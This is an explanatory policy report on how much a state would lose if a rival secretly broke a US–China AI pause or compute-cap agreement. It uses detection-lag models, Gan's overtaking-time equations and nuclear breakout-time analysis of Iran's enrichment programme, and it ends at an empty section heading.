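# What a state loses if a rival cheats on an AI restraint agreement

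## What counts as being cheated, and how the loss is measured

In a restraint agreement, states agree to pause, cap or slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of their day. Researchers have proposed several such agreements, but no states have yet concluded one. The proposals arose partly because advanced AI may do harm that crosses borders, and partly because a country that slows down alone may lose its technological position to one that does not. The standard objection is that one party could stop while the other carried on in secret. How much the honest party would lose depends on how fast the secret programme advances, how long it stays hidden, how long the honest party takes to respond, and how quickly it recovers afterwards.

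Developers build a frontier model by training it, which means running a computer process that adjusts the model's weights until its output improves. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training uses compute, a term for the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer runs and, more loosely, for the amount of calculation the chips perform. Engineers count that calculation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a given amount of compute produce a better model. The difference between compute and algorithmic progress matters for cheating because an inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but a better method may exist only in a researcher's memory.

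### Four forms of agreement

Under an advance-warning agreement, each state tells the other before it starts a large training run, and development continues. An article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and strategy, describes a version for the United States and China in which the parties declare any run above a set amount of computation, monitors watch it, and an undeclared run is a breach. According to the article, this is a weaker bargain than a cap, and a state that expects a large lead to become lasting and decisive would turn it down because it has little reason to warn the rival it is about to leave behind.

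A cap forbids training runs above a certain size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ and no controls below that. Existing models already exceed this limit (they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), so in practice the cap would halt frontier training. Better algorithms would slowly undo the cap by producing more capable models with the same compute, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms. Without that restriction, a state could fall behind even if nobody broke a rule.

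A full pause stops capability research at every scale while safety research continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival states. Its main example is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training happens only in audited clusters.

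States keep adding chips during such a pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a state that breaks the pause after two years has sixteen times the hardware it started with. An agreement to reduce chip stocks would work against this growth, because the parties would scrap or disable some of their chips. Scher and colleagues propose gathering existing chips into monitored facilities and tracking new ones as they leave the factory, which would control the stock without requiring it to shrink. A state would cheat on a stock limit by keeping hidden compute, meaning chips it neither declares nor opens to inspection.

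How much a party must do to cheat depends on the form of the agreement. Under a warning agreement, a party may already be training at the frontier and need only stop reporting the training, whereas a party that has scrapped its chips must first replace them.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China, the two states these proposals are meant for, have not agreed to a limit of any of these kinds. In November 2024, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That agreement restricts a use of AI but not its development. Officials held a first AI dialogue in September 2026 under the two countries' trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month,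 presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping established a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They did not agree to slow development, as the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* notes.

Both governments have spoken against slowing down. Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that China's government sees the idea as an American effort to assert technological dominance.

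The US and China planned a further exchange for November. As of 17 November they had announced no separate date for it, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or which incidents would count. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer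 China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

No AI restraint agreement is in force, so there is no record of cheating to study. The AI figures in this and later sections come from models, scenarios and analogies.

### The dates of a violation

A violation unfolds through a series of dates, and its cost depends on the gaps between them.

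1. Preparation: the violator sets aside chips, staff and a site. Some of this may be lawful.
2. Start: the violator does the first work that the agreement forbids.
3. First detectable sign: an odd power draw, perhaps, or a shipment of chips that never reached its declared address.
4. Finding: the other state concludes that a violation has occurred, firmly enough to act on it.
5. Decision: its government chooses what to do.
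6. Effective response: the countermeasure begins to work, for instance because the cheated state's own training is running again.
7. Recovery: the cheated state draws level.

Cold War arms control used similar divisions. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, the treaty on long-range nuclear arms then under negotiation with the Soviet Union. The assessment separated the tasks of collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having timely countermeasures.

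Deciding whether a sign of cheating amounts to a violation is partly a political judgement. When Washington and Moscow negotiated over a nuclear test ban in 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests. The parties to an AI agreement could shorten such arguments by settling in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, and the article's model agreement includes such terms.

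The detection lag runs from the start to the finding. The response delay runs from the finding to the effective response, so it includes the time a government spends making up its mind. Their sum is how long the violator advances against a rival that is standing still, unless the agreement expires first and the rival resumes work anyway. Hence:

exposure = the smaller of (detection lag + response delay) and the remaining term

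secret gain = the violator's pace × exposure

Gan uses the same expression for the exposure of a paused leader. Pace is measured in months of progress per calendar month, where a month of progress is how far the cheated state's own frontier would advance in one month at full speed. If the pace varies, the formula uses its average over the exposure.

Suppose two states agree to a 36-month pause, and one starts cheating at month 10. The other reaches a finding eight months later and needs three more to restart its own training. The exposure is 11 months, although 26 remained in the pause. If the secret programme moves at half the cheated state's full speed, the secret gain is 5.5 months of progress. Had the cheating begun at month 30 with the same delays, the pause would have ended before the cheated state could restart, so the exposure would have been six months and the gain three. The halt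 that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades, so its expiry would not limit the exposure in this way.

Measuring the loss in months of progress is convenient, but the amount of progress made in a month varies. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it covers the second half of that distance in about the last three months. A secret gain of three months could therefore matter far more near the end than early on, when it might be minor.

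Detection also has a deadline, called the response window, which is the latest time after a violation starts at which a finding still allows an effective response. Gan gives the case of a follower that begins a secret advance at month 12 of a 24-month pause and needs 8.6 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. Inspectors who find the advance after ten months have met a one-year detection standard, which would have been adequate at the beginning of the pause, but they are too late because the follower has already passed that frontier.

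Openly withdrawing from an agreement may hurt the other party badly, but it is not cheating in the sense used here, because the state announces that it is leaving. The detection lag is zero, and only the response delay remains. If the treaty requires notice, the other party can prepare during the notice period, and the exposure may vanish. A state that lawfully accumulated chips during a long pause still has an advantage, because it can restart quickly on the day it leaves. If a state cheats first and withdraws once its rival finds out, the exposure is measured from when the secret cheating began.

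### Leaders, followers and equals

The damage from a secret gain depends on who was ahead. When a follower cheats a leader, the existing lead reduces the damage. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If a rival secretly gains four months on a leader with a six-month lead, the leader is worse off but still ahead. For the leader to stay ahead, exposure has to be shorter than the overtaking time, which is how long the secret programme needs to reach the paused leader (Gan calls this "catch-up time").

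No such line exists when a leader cheats a follower, because the violator was already ahead. Someone has to decide how much further ahead would be intolerable. The part of Gan's model that calculates the overtaking time has no equivalent for a leader's breach, so the main example assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond.

When rivals are equal, neither has a lead to protect it, so any secret advance puts the violator ahead at once. Gan finds that if any lead at all were decisive, no finite amount of monitoring could deter a breach. An agreement between equals therefore assumes that a state can survive a rival's small lead, and the parties need some idea of how large a lead they could not survive.

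### Four outcomes and two baselines

Each state either complies or advances, so it faces four possible outcomes: both comply, both race, it cheats while its rival complies, or its rival cheats while it complies. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, analysed this structure in 1978 in his work on the security dilemma, which Gan summarises as a situation where a country's effort to protect its own position can provoke a response that leaves both worse off. Jervis gave particular weight to how much a state loses when it is exploited. A state that could absorb a rival's cheating can risk cooperating, but one that a single betrayal might ruin will arm, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

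Gan assumes that each state ranks successful cheating first, then an agreement both sides keep, then an open race, and last, waiting while the rival advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to a race. Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore quoted by CBS News, also describes the US–China rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. Gan ranks a kept agreement above a race because racing is costly and dangerous. In his scenario, a 12-month joint pause lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, though both numbers follow from the scenario's inputs and are not estimates of the real danger.

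The victim's loss is larger when measured against a kept agreement than against the open race it would have faced had it never signed. The loss relative to the agreement includes everything the violation destroyed, including the safety that a joint pause would have provided, while the loss relative to the race is only what the state gave up by waiting. In Gan's illustrative units, a kept agreement is worth 2.5 to each state, a race 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so a state that doesn't respond to a betrayal loses 1.9 relative to the agreement and 0.4 relative to the race.

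A government deciding whether to sign should mainly compare being cheated with a race, since a race is what it gets by refusing. Once it has signed, it can compare being cheated with a kept agreement to see what good inspection and prompt response are worth. If the victim finds out in time and restarts, Gan gives it the full value of the race, so it loses only the cost of monitoring by signing. That assumption is generous, because it treats a race that begins late, after a rival's head start, as equal to one that begins on time.

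The baselines also give different results if the loss is measured only by position, meaning a state's lead or lag against its rival. In the table, the exposure lasts ten months and the secret programme makes half a month of progress per month. All the numbers are invented, and the losses are in months of progress.

| Who cheats whom | Violator's pace in an open race | Loss against the kept agreement | Loss against the open race |
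|---|---|---|---|
| A slower follower cheats the leader | 0.8 | 5 | 7 |
| One equal cheats another | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |
| A faster leader cheats the follower | 1.25 | 5 | 2.5 |

If both sides had kept the agreement, the gap would have stayed the same, so the victim is five months worse off in every case. In an open race, the leader would have pulled two months further ahead over the ten months, so by pausing it gave up those two months as well. The follower would have fallen another 2.5 months behind anyway, so the cheating accounts for only half of its decline.

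The leader's loss in position is therefore larger when measured against an open race than against a kept agreement. In Gan's payoffs, the loss is always larger when measured against the kept agreement, because the payoffs include the danger of racing, which the table leaves out. A government that valued its lead above the safety a pause would bring might well prefer the open race to a kept agreement, and it would then have no reason to sign, however good the inspections were.

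## How nuclear breakout time is calculated and used

Arms control experts have studied a similar problem in nuclear programmes for decades. They usually describe it in terms of breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear bomb. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to keep breakout time at about a year, so that other states would have time to respond. If breakout takes longer than the detection lag and response delay combined, other states can step in before the violator has enough material for a bomb.

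### What the number measures

The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) points out that every country has a breakout time, whether or not it wants a bomb. Breakout time covers only the production of the nuclear material. A state with enough highly enriched uranium still has to convert it from gas to metal, shape it into a core, assemble the other components and fit the weapon to a missile. Former US officials have said that this takes about a year. According to leaked reports, an assessment for Israel's defence minister in June 2020 concluded that Iran could produce the material in six months but would need about two years to build a bomb.

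Analysts end the breakout estimate at the point when a state has enough nuclear material for a weapon, because acquiring that material is the hardest step in making one (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. The remaining work is harder to detect. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, a state could make the other components on a laboratory scale while still enriching uranium.

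### Why 5,000 centrifuges need about a year

The calculation uses an amount of material defined by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of U-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb relies on. Weapon-grade uranium is about 90 percent U-235, so roughly 28 kg of it contains that amount. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kg. The agency uses these figures to plan inspections, and they allow for losses in manufacturing. Experienced nuclear powers have built warheads with less.

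Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent U-235. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas, so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outwards and the plant can draw off gas slightly richer in U-235. One machine achieves little, so plants link many of them in cascades. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which reflect both how much uranium the plant processes and how far it enriches it. The standard formula is:

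separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of U-235 in each. Because no U-235 disappears during enrichment, the plant needs F = P × (p − w) ÷ (f − w) kilograms of feed.

A plant that leaves 0.3 percent U-235 in its waste needs about 6,100 kg of natural uranium and 5,360 SWU to produce one significant quantity. If it leaves 0.4 percent, it needs about 8,000 kg of natural uranium but only 4,740 SWU. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, uses a round figure of 5,000 SWU.

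Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, has averaged 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute. At 1 SWU each, 5,000 machines would take about a year to supply 5,000 SWU, and at 0.75 they would take 16 months. The IR-1's output is fairly well known from more than a decade of IAEA reports. The New York Times reported in 2015 that the United States also tests its assumptions on its own cascade of IR-1s. Estimates for newer models are less certain. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* puts two of them, the IR-2m and the IR-4, at 3 to 5 SWU a year.

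### How a stockpile shortens the time

A state that holds enriched uranium has already done part of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, who call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". Most of the work goes into the first few percent of enrichment, because the plant still has to process a very large amount of U-238 at that stage.

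The table applies the formula to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, each with a capacity of 1 SWU a year, producing one significant quantity. The waste contains 0.3 percent U-235 in the first row and the same concentration as natural uranium in the others.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7% U-235) | 6,100 kg | 5,360 SWU | 13 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | 3.5 months |
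| Enriched to 20% | 130 kg | 430 SWU | 1 month |
| Enriched to 60% | 42 kg | 115 SWU | 8 days |

These times assume that no machines break, and they exclude the time a state would need to rearrange its cascades. The table still shows why 20 percent enrichment alarmed Iran's opponents, since more than nine-tenths of the work is done by that point.

The Washington Institute found that Iran, with the roughly 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges it had working before the 2015 agreement, would have needed six to seven months to break out from natural uranium but only three from its stock of 3.5 percent enriched uranium. The shorter time depends on having enough of that stock, and FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, puts the amount needed for one significant quantity at roughly 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium. With less, Iran would have had to enrich some natural uranium to weapons grade. Negotiators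 could therefore lengthen breakout time by limiting the centrifuges, the stock or both.

A stock of enriched uranium reduces the work left to produce weapons-grade material but does not make the centrifuges faster, whereas an AI system can speed up the development of its successor.

### The one-year target

In 2013, before an interim agreement took effect, Iran's breakout time was two to three months. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran was then operating more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and held about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Under the interim agreement, Iran stopped enriching to 20 percent and diluted or converted that stock.

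The final agreement of 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), went further. Iran concluded it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years and to holding 300 kg of gas enriched to 3.67 percent for fifteen. These limits put breakout at more than a year if nobody interfered, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. The Obama administration estimated it at about 12 months, and Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence under Trump, gave a similar assessment in January 2019.

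The formula gives a similar answer. The 300 kg of gas contains about 200 kg of uranium, and enriching it to its current level took about 940 SWU, which leaves about 4,420 SWU still to do. The permitted machines could do that in ten and a half months at 1 SWU each a year, or in 14 months at 0.75.

The main dispute was over how many centrifuges Iran could add after it broke the agreement. Iran had dismantled and stored about 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, and American officials assumed in 2015 that it would not reinstall them during a breakout. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* assumes that it would, and estimates a breakout time of eight months for 2016–2019. Iran did reinstall such centrifuges fairly quickly after 2018, which counts in favour of the Institute's shorter estimate. A blog post, *Coming Up Short*, estimates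 four to five months by assuming that Iran could install six cascades a month, with each centrifuge delivering 6 SWU a year.

The one-year margin was also temporary. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that breakout time would have fallen to about ten weeks in year 13 and under three weeks in year 16, even if Iran had obeyed every rule.

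Iran's breakout time fell much sooner than that. Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in steps from May 2019. By June 2020, estimates of breakout time ranged from three to six months. By September 2022, Iran's operating centrifuges could do about 16,600 SWU a year, according to *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022). At that rate, Iran could have produced one significant quantity from natural uranium in about four months, even without a stockpile of enriched uranium. It also had a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran Watch estimated, evidently before the 2025 bombing, that Iran might be able to enrich enough uranium for five weapons within about a week.

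### After the strikes of June 2025

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could produce the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they raised the estimate to nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Both figures are for a finished weapon, so they are not comparable with the JCPOA's 12 months, which covered only producing the uranium.

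The estimate had not changed by May 2026, although the United States and Israel had begun a second war in February. Their attacks concentrated on conventional military targets. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told reporters that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. David Albright, a former inspector, thought Israel's killing of Iranian scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

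Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with any confidence, because both main inputs are missing. In November 2026, the IAEA could not verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). At 60 percent purity, the highly enriched stock holds about 265 kg of U-235, or ten significant quantities. The number of centrifuges is also uncertain, because Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022 and the IAEA (2025) has said that it cannot restore its knowledge of how many Iran has made since.

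The dispute over access continues. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, 2026). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

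### How often inspectors have to look

A long breakout time is of little use if inspectors come too rarely. The IAEA therefore bases the frequency of its checks on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. A 2001 IAEA glossary defined detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion of material and its discovery. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that, in the standard case, detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency derives its timeliness goals from this rule.

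| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% U-235, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are for a state that has already built every facility it needs, tested its processes with substitute materials and finished the non-nuclear components. They exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the device. A country that has never made a bomb would find it hard to prepare this fully, but the detection goals give a state that has done so in secret too much time. In the first two rows the conversion time is shorter than the goal, so such a state could divert the material just after an inspection and finish the metal parts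 before the next one. The agency may also accept longer detection times in countries where it has concluded that no undeclared material or activity exists.

Iran's missing 60 percent enriched uranium falls in the one-month category. In June 2026, the IAEA had not seen the stock for nearly a year and reported that verification was "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice" (quoted in Al-Monitor, 2026).

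### Sneak-out

In the usual breakout scenario, a state uses plants that inspectors know about, and either expels the inspectors or races to finish between their visits. In a "sneak-out", it produces the material at a secret site. The calculation is the same, but outsiders don't know how many machines are running or when they started, and may not learn of the attempt until it is over.

The JCPOA's one-year figure applied to the declared plants. A much smaller secret plant could be enough if the state could feed it from an existing stock of enriched uranium. A hidden hall with 200 centrifuges of 6 SWU a year each would need about four and a half years to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium, but five weeks from 42 kg of 60 percent uranium. The 440 kg of such uranium now unaccounted for therefore matters a great deal, even with the large plants destroyed.

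The IAEA's record is weaker against secret sites than against declared ones. Baker found that its older safeguards, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, some for years. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. In every case, though, other states discovered the weapons programme or the government abandoned it before it produced a weapon. After Iraq, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. Baker knows of no major failure under these stronger rules. That is encouraging, but there have been few known attempts at serious violations under them.

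Iran's newest enrichment plant is between a declared site and a secret one. Iran told the IAEA about the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), as of November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

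### Criticisms of the measure

Critics say breakout estimates tend to assume the worst. An analyst has to guess how quickly the state could rearrange its cascades, how many machines would break and how much material it would waste, and often picks the values that favour the violator. Some pessimism is reasonable in a figure meant to provide a safety margin. But official estimates aren't always pessimistic. The American figure of 12 months left out Iran's stored centrifuges, and a harsher assumption shortened it by a third.

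The Arms Control Association also objects that a government would be unlikely to risk sanctions or war for a single untested weapon, which would be a poor deterrent. Producing enough material for several would take longer and give others more chance to notice. This objection is strong for a country that starts from natural uranium, where five bombs take five times the work of one, but much weaker once a large enriched stock exists. Iran Watch estimated that Iran could produce enough material for five weapons in a week and for eight in less than two weeks.

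Critics also complain that breakout time makes the danger look closer than it is, because people confuse having enough material for a bomb with having a finished one. The Arms Control Association warns that governments may then use a short breakout time to justify a military strike. Defenders of the measure can answer that outsiders see the programme best while the material is still in a known plant. Both points seem right. A state needs longer than the breakout time to build a usable weapon, but others may have no longer than the breakout time to reliably watch and stop it.

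The most serious criticism of breakout time is that it measures ability but not intent. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to between three and six months. Yet the US State Department judged in 2020 that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed to develop a weapon. Iran's breaches were reversible, and it announced them to the IAEA in advance. The Arms Control Association sees them as a way to press for sanctions relief, and argues that diplomacy should address a government's reasons for wanting a bomb as well as its centrifuges.

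That is a good argument against treating a short breakout time as evidence of a plan to build a bomb. It is weaker against limiting centrifuges, and the Arms Control Association itself supports such limits. A government can change its mind faster than it can build an enrichment plant, and inspectors can count centrifuges far more easily than they can find out what a leader wants. If other states misjudge the leader, a long breakout time protects them, but only if they use the time to respond. In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé raised the problem that they might not.

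### When every state could rebuild

In the Iranian case, one state is under suspicion and much stronger ones can respond. Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist, considered a different situation in his 2009 essay *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, in which every country has given up its nuclear weapons but a dozen or so still know how to make them. Schelling expected these countries to keep plans for rebuilding at short notice and for attacking each other's nuclear facilities. Whoever rebuilt first could coerce the others or strike them. He argued that any serious crisis could therefore set off a race to rebuild, because each government would fear that a rival had already started.

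A long breakout time offers less protection in such a race. Suppose that two disarmed states each need six months to build a weapon. One starts in secret, and the other finds out two months later and starts at once. The cheater will then be the only nuclear power for two months. If both needed two years, the head start would still be two months, although there would be far more time for diplomacy before either had a weapon. The head start equals the time between the two starts, adjusted for any difference in the states' breakout times. An AI pause between the United States and China would be much like this case, because each side's most obvious response to cheating would be to restart its own development.

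Equal readiness could discourage cheating, since a state that expects its rival to notice quickly and rebuild just as fast has little to gain. But a government that must react within days has little time to check whether an alarm is real. If it restarts work because of a false report, its rival will see it violating the agreement.

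## How long a secret AI programme would need

The nuclear calculation divides the remaining enrichment work by the rate at which the centrifuges do it. An AI estimate likewise divides the remaining progress by the pace of the secret programme, but AI progress has no unit as exact as the separative work unit, and the pace changes along the way. The two main estimates are far apart. Gan calculates that a follower could draw level with a paused leader in a year or less, while the Plan A scenario estimates that a hidden programme would need more than a decade to become decisive.

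Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from their endpoints. Gan's overtaking time ends when the violator reaches the level at which its rival stopped. Breakout time ends when the violator reaches the capability that the agreement exists to prevent, which in Plan A is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field. Gan also assumes that the violator secretly runs its whole national programme, while Plan A assumes that it has only the chips it managed to hide.

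### What goes into the estimate

The main inputs are the level of AI that the agreement permits, the hidden compute, the algorithms, the staff, and the help that existing AI models can give. Gan combines most of them in one equation:

pace of progress = research productivity × √(compute used for research)

A programme's pace scales with the square root of its compute, so one with a hundredth of its rival's compute moves at a tenth of its rival's pace. Research productivity depends on how capable the programme's AI already is. Gan assumes that productivity rises tenfold between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

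An agreement that freezes AI at a high level shortens the time a secret programme would need, because the violator has less progress left to make and better tools for making it.

A state needs few chips to break a cap on training compute. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, about 1,000 H100s would take a month to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, and 500,000 would take less than an hour and a half. But developers have already trained models above that limit, so one just above it would be no threat to anyone, and the time to the first breach is almost no help in estimating breakout time.

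Algorithms are harder to take away than chips. A violator starts with every method its researchers know when the agreement begins, and it can add whatever others publish or its spies steal. It also needs people who can run large training projects. So few people can do this that their absence from the declared laboratories might attract attention. Gan's equation has no separate term for staff. Existing AI models could do some of the staff's work, but they would run on hidden chips that the programme needs for its experiments.

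### A follower chasing a halted leader

Gan's follower advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, which we can call a. Diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader through publication, copying, hiring or theft, closes a fixed share, d, of whatever gap remains. If the leader has halted and the gap is G, the gap shrinks each month by

a + d × G

To find out when it closes, add the constant a/d to the gap. The sum, G + a/d, shrinks at the constant rate d, because d × (G + a/d) equals a + dG. After t months it is therefore e^(−dt) times its original size. The follower draws level when only a/d is left, which happens after

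overtaking time = ln(1 + dG/a) ÷ d

where G is the gap at the moment of the halt.

A follower that is six months behind would need more than six months to draw level, because much of its pace came from learning from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn and depends more on its own research. The table applies the formula to a follower that was matching the leader's speed before the halt. Each month, its own research adds 0.2 months of progress and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap.

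| Gap left (months of progress) | Follower's pace (months of progress per month) | Months since the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 8.2 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 12.0 |

The follower covers the first two months of progress in 2.3 months but takes almost four over the last one.

The twelve months and the six-month lag are both inputs to Gan's model. He takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters chose them by judgement, and calculates how much diffusion there must be for both to hold. In the full version of the model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The result is sensitive to the lag. In the simpler version above, with the same overtaking time, the diffusion share would be 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag.

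Nobody has measured this share directly, and other forecasters expect the follower to catch up sooner. Scher and colleagues' estimate for the nearest Chinese company is about six months, half of Gan's figure. If diffusion matters less than Gan supposes, and the follower has kept up mainly through its own work, the shorter estimate is more accurate.

### Compute that keeps growing

The table above applies to a violation that starts on the first day of a pause. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so it needs less time to overtake the leader. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which under the square-root rule doubles the follower's research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating 12 months into the pause needs 8.61 months to overtake, and one that starts after 24 months needs 5.74, even though the capability gap is the same.

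The time does not fall as fast as research capacity grows, since in Gan's model more chips speed up the follower's own research but not its diffusion. A follower that relies less on diffusion loses this brake. Gan keeps the six-month lag and varies how the follower had been keeping up:

| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Follower's research capacity relative to the leader's | Starts cheating at month 0 | At month 12 | At month 24 |
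|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| None | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

A follower that is six months behind the leader but has the same compute overtakes it in 4.4 months. It needs less than six months because the leader had fewer chips when it made the same progress. Two years into a pause, such a follower would need about five weeks.

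Less diffusion slows the follower down if its own research stays the same. The table might suggest the opposite because Gan raises the follower's own research to make up for what it no longer learns from the leader. Halving the diffusion rate lengthens the overtaking time at the start of the pause from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. In the model, a leader therefore gains somewhat more by guarding its methods than by moderately restricting its rival's hardware. Gan doesn't estimate what any of these measures would cost or whether they would work.

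The decline in overtaking time is more robust than its starting value. When Gan doubles the length of a full-speed race from 18 to 36 months and refits the model, the overtaking time still falls from 12 months to 5.80 after two years. It falls because compute grows. If the parties also froze their chip stocks, a violator who waited would gain nothing from new hardware, and the overtaking time would stay roughly the same unless better algorithms shortened it.

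In all these cases the follower runs its normal national programme, with a growing stock of chips, and nobody notices. Inspections under an agreement are meant to prevent this, so Gan's figures are best read as the time a follower needs to overtake if inspection of the big data centres fails. If inspection works, the violator has only what it hid beforehand.

### Plan A's estimate for hidden chips

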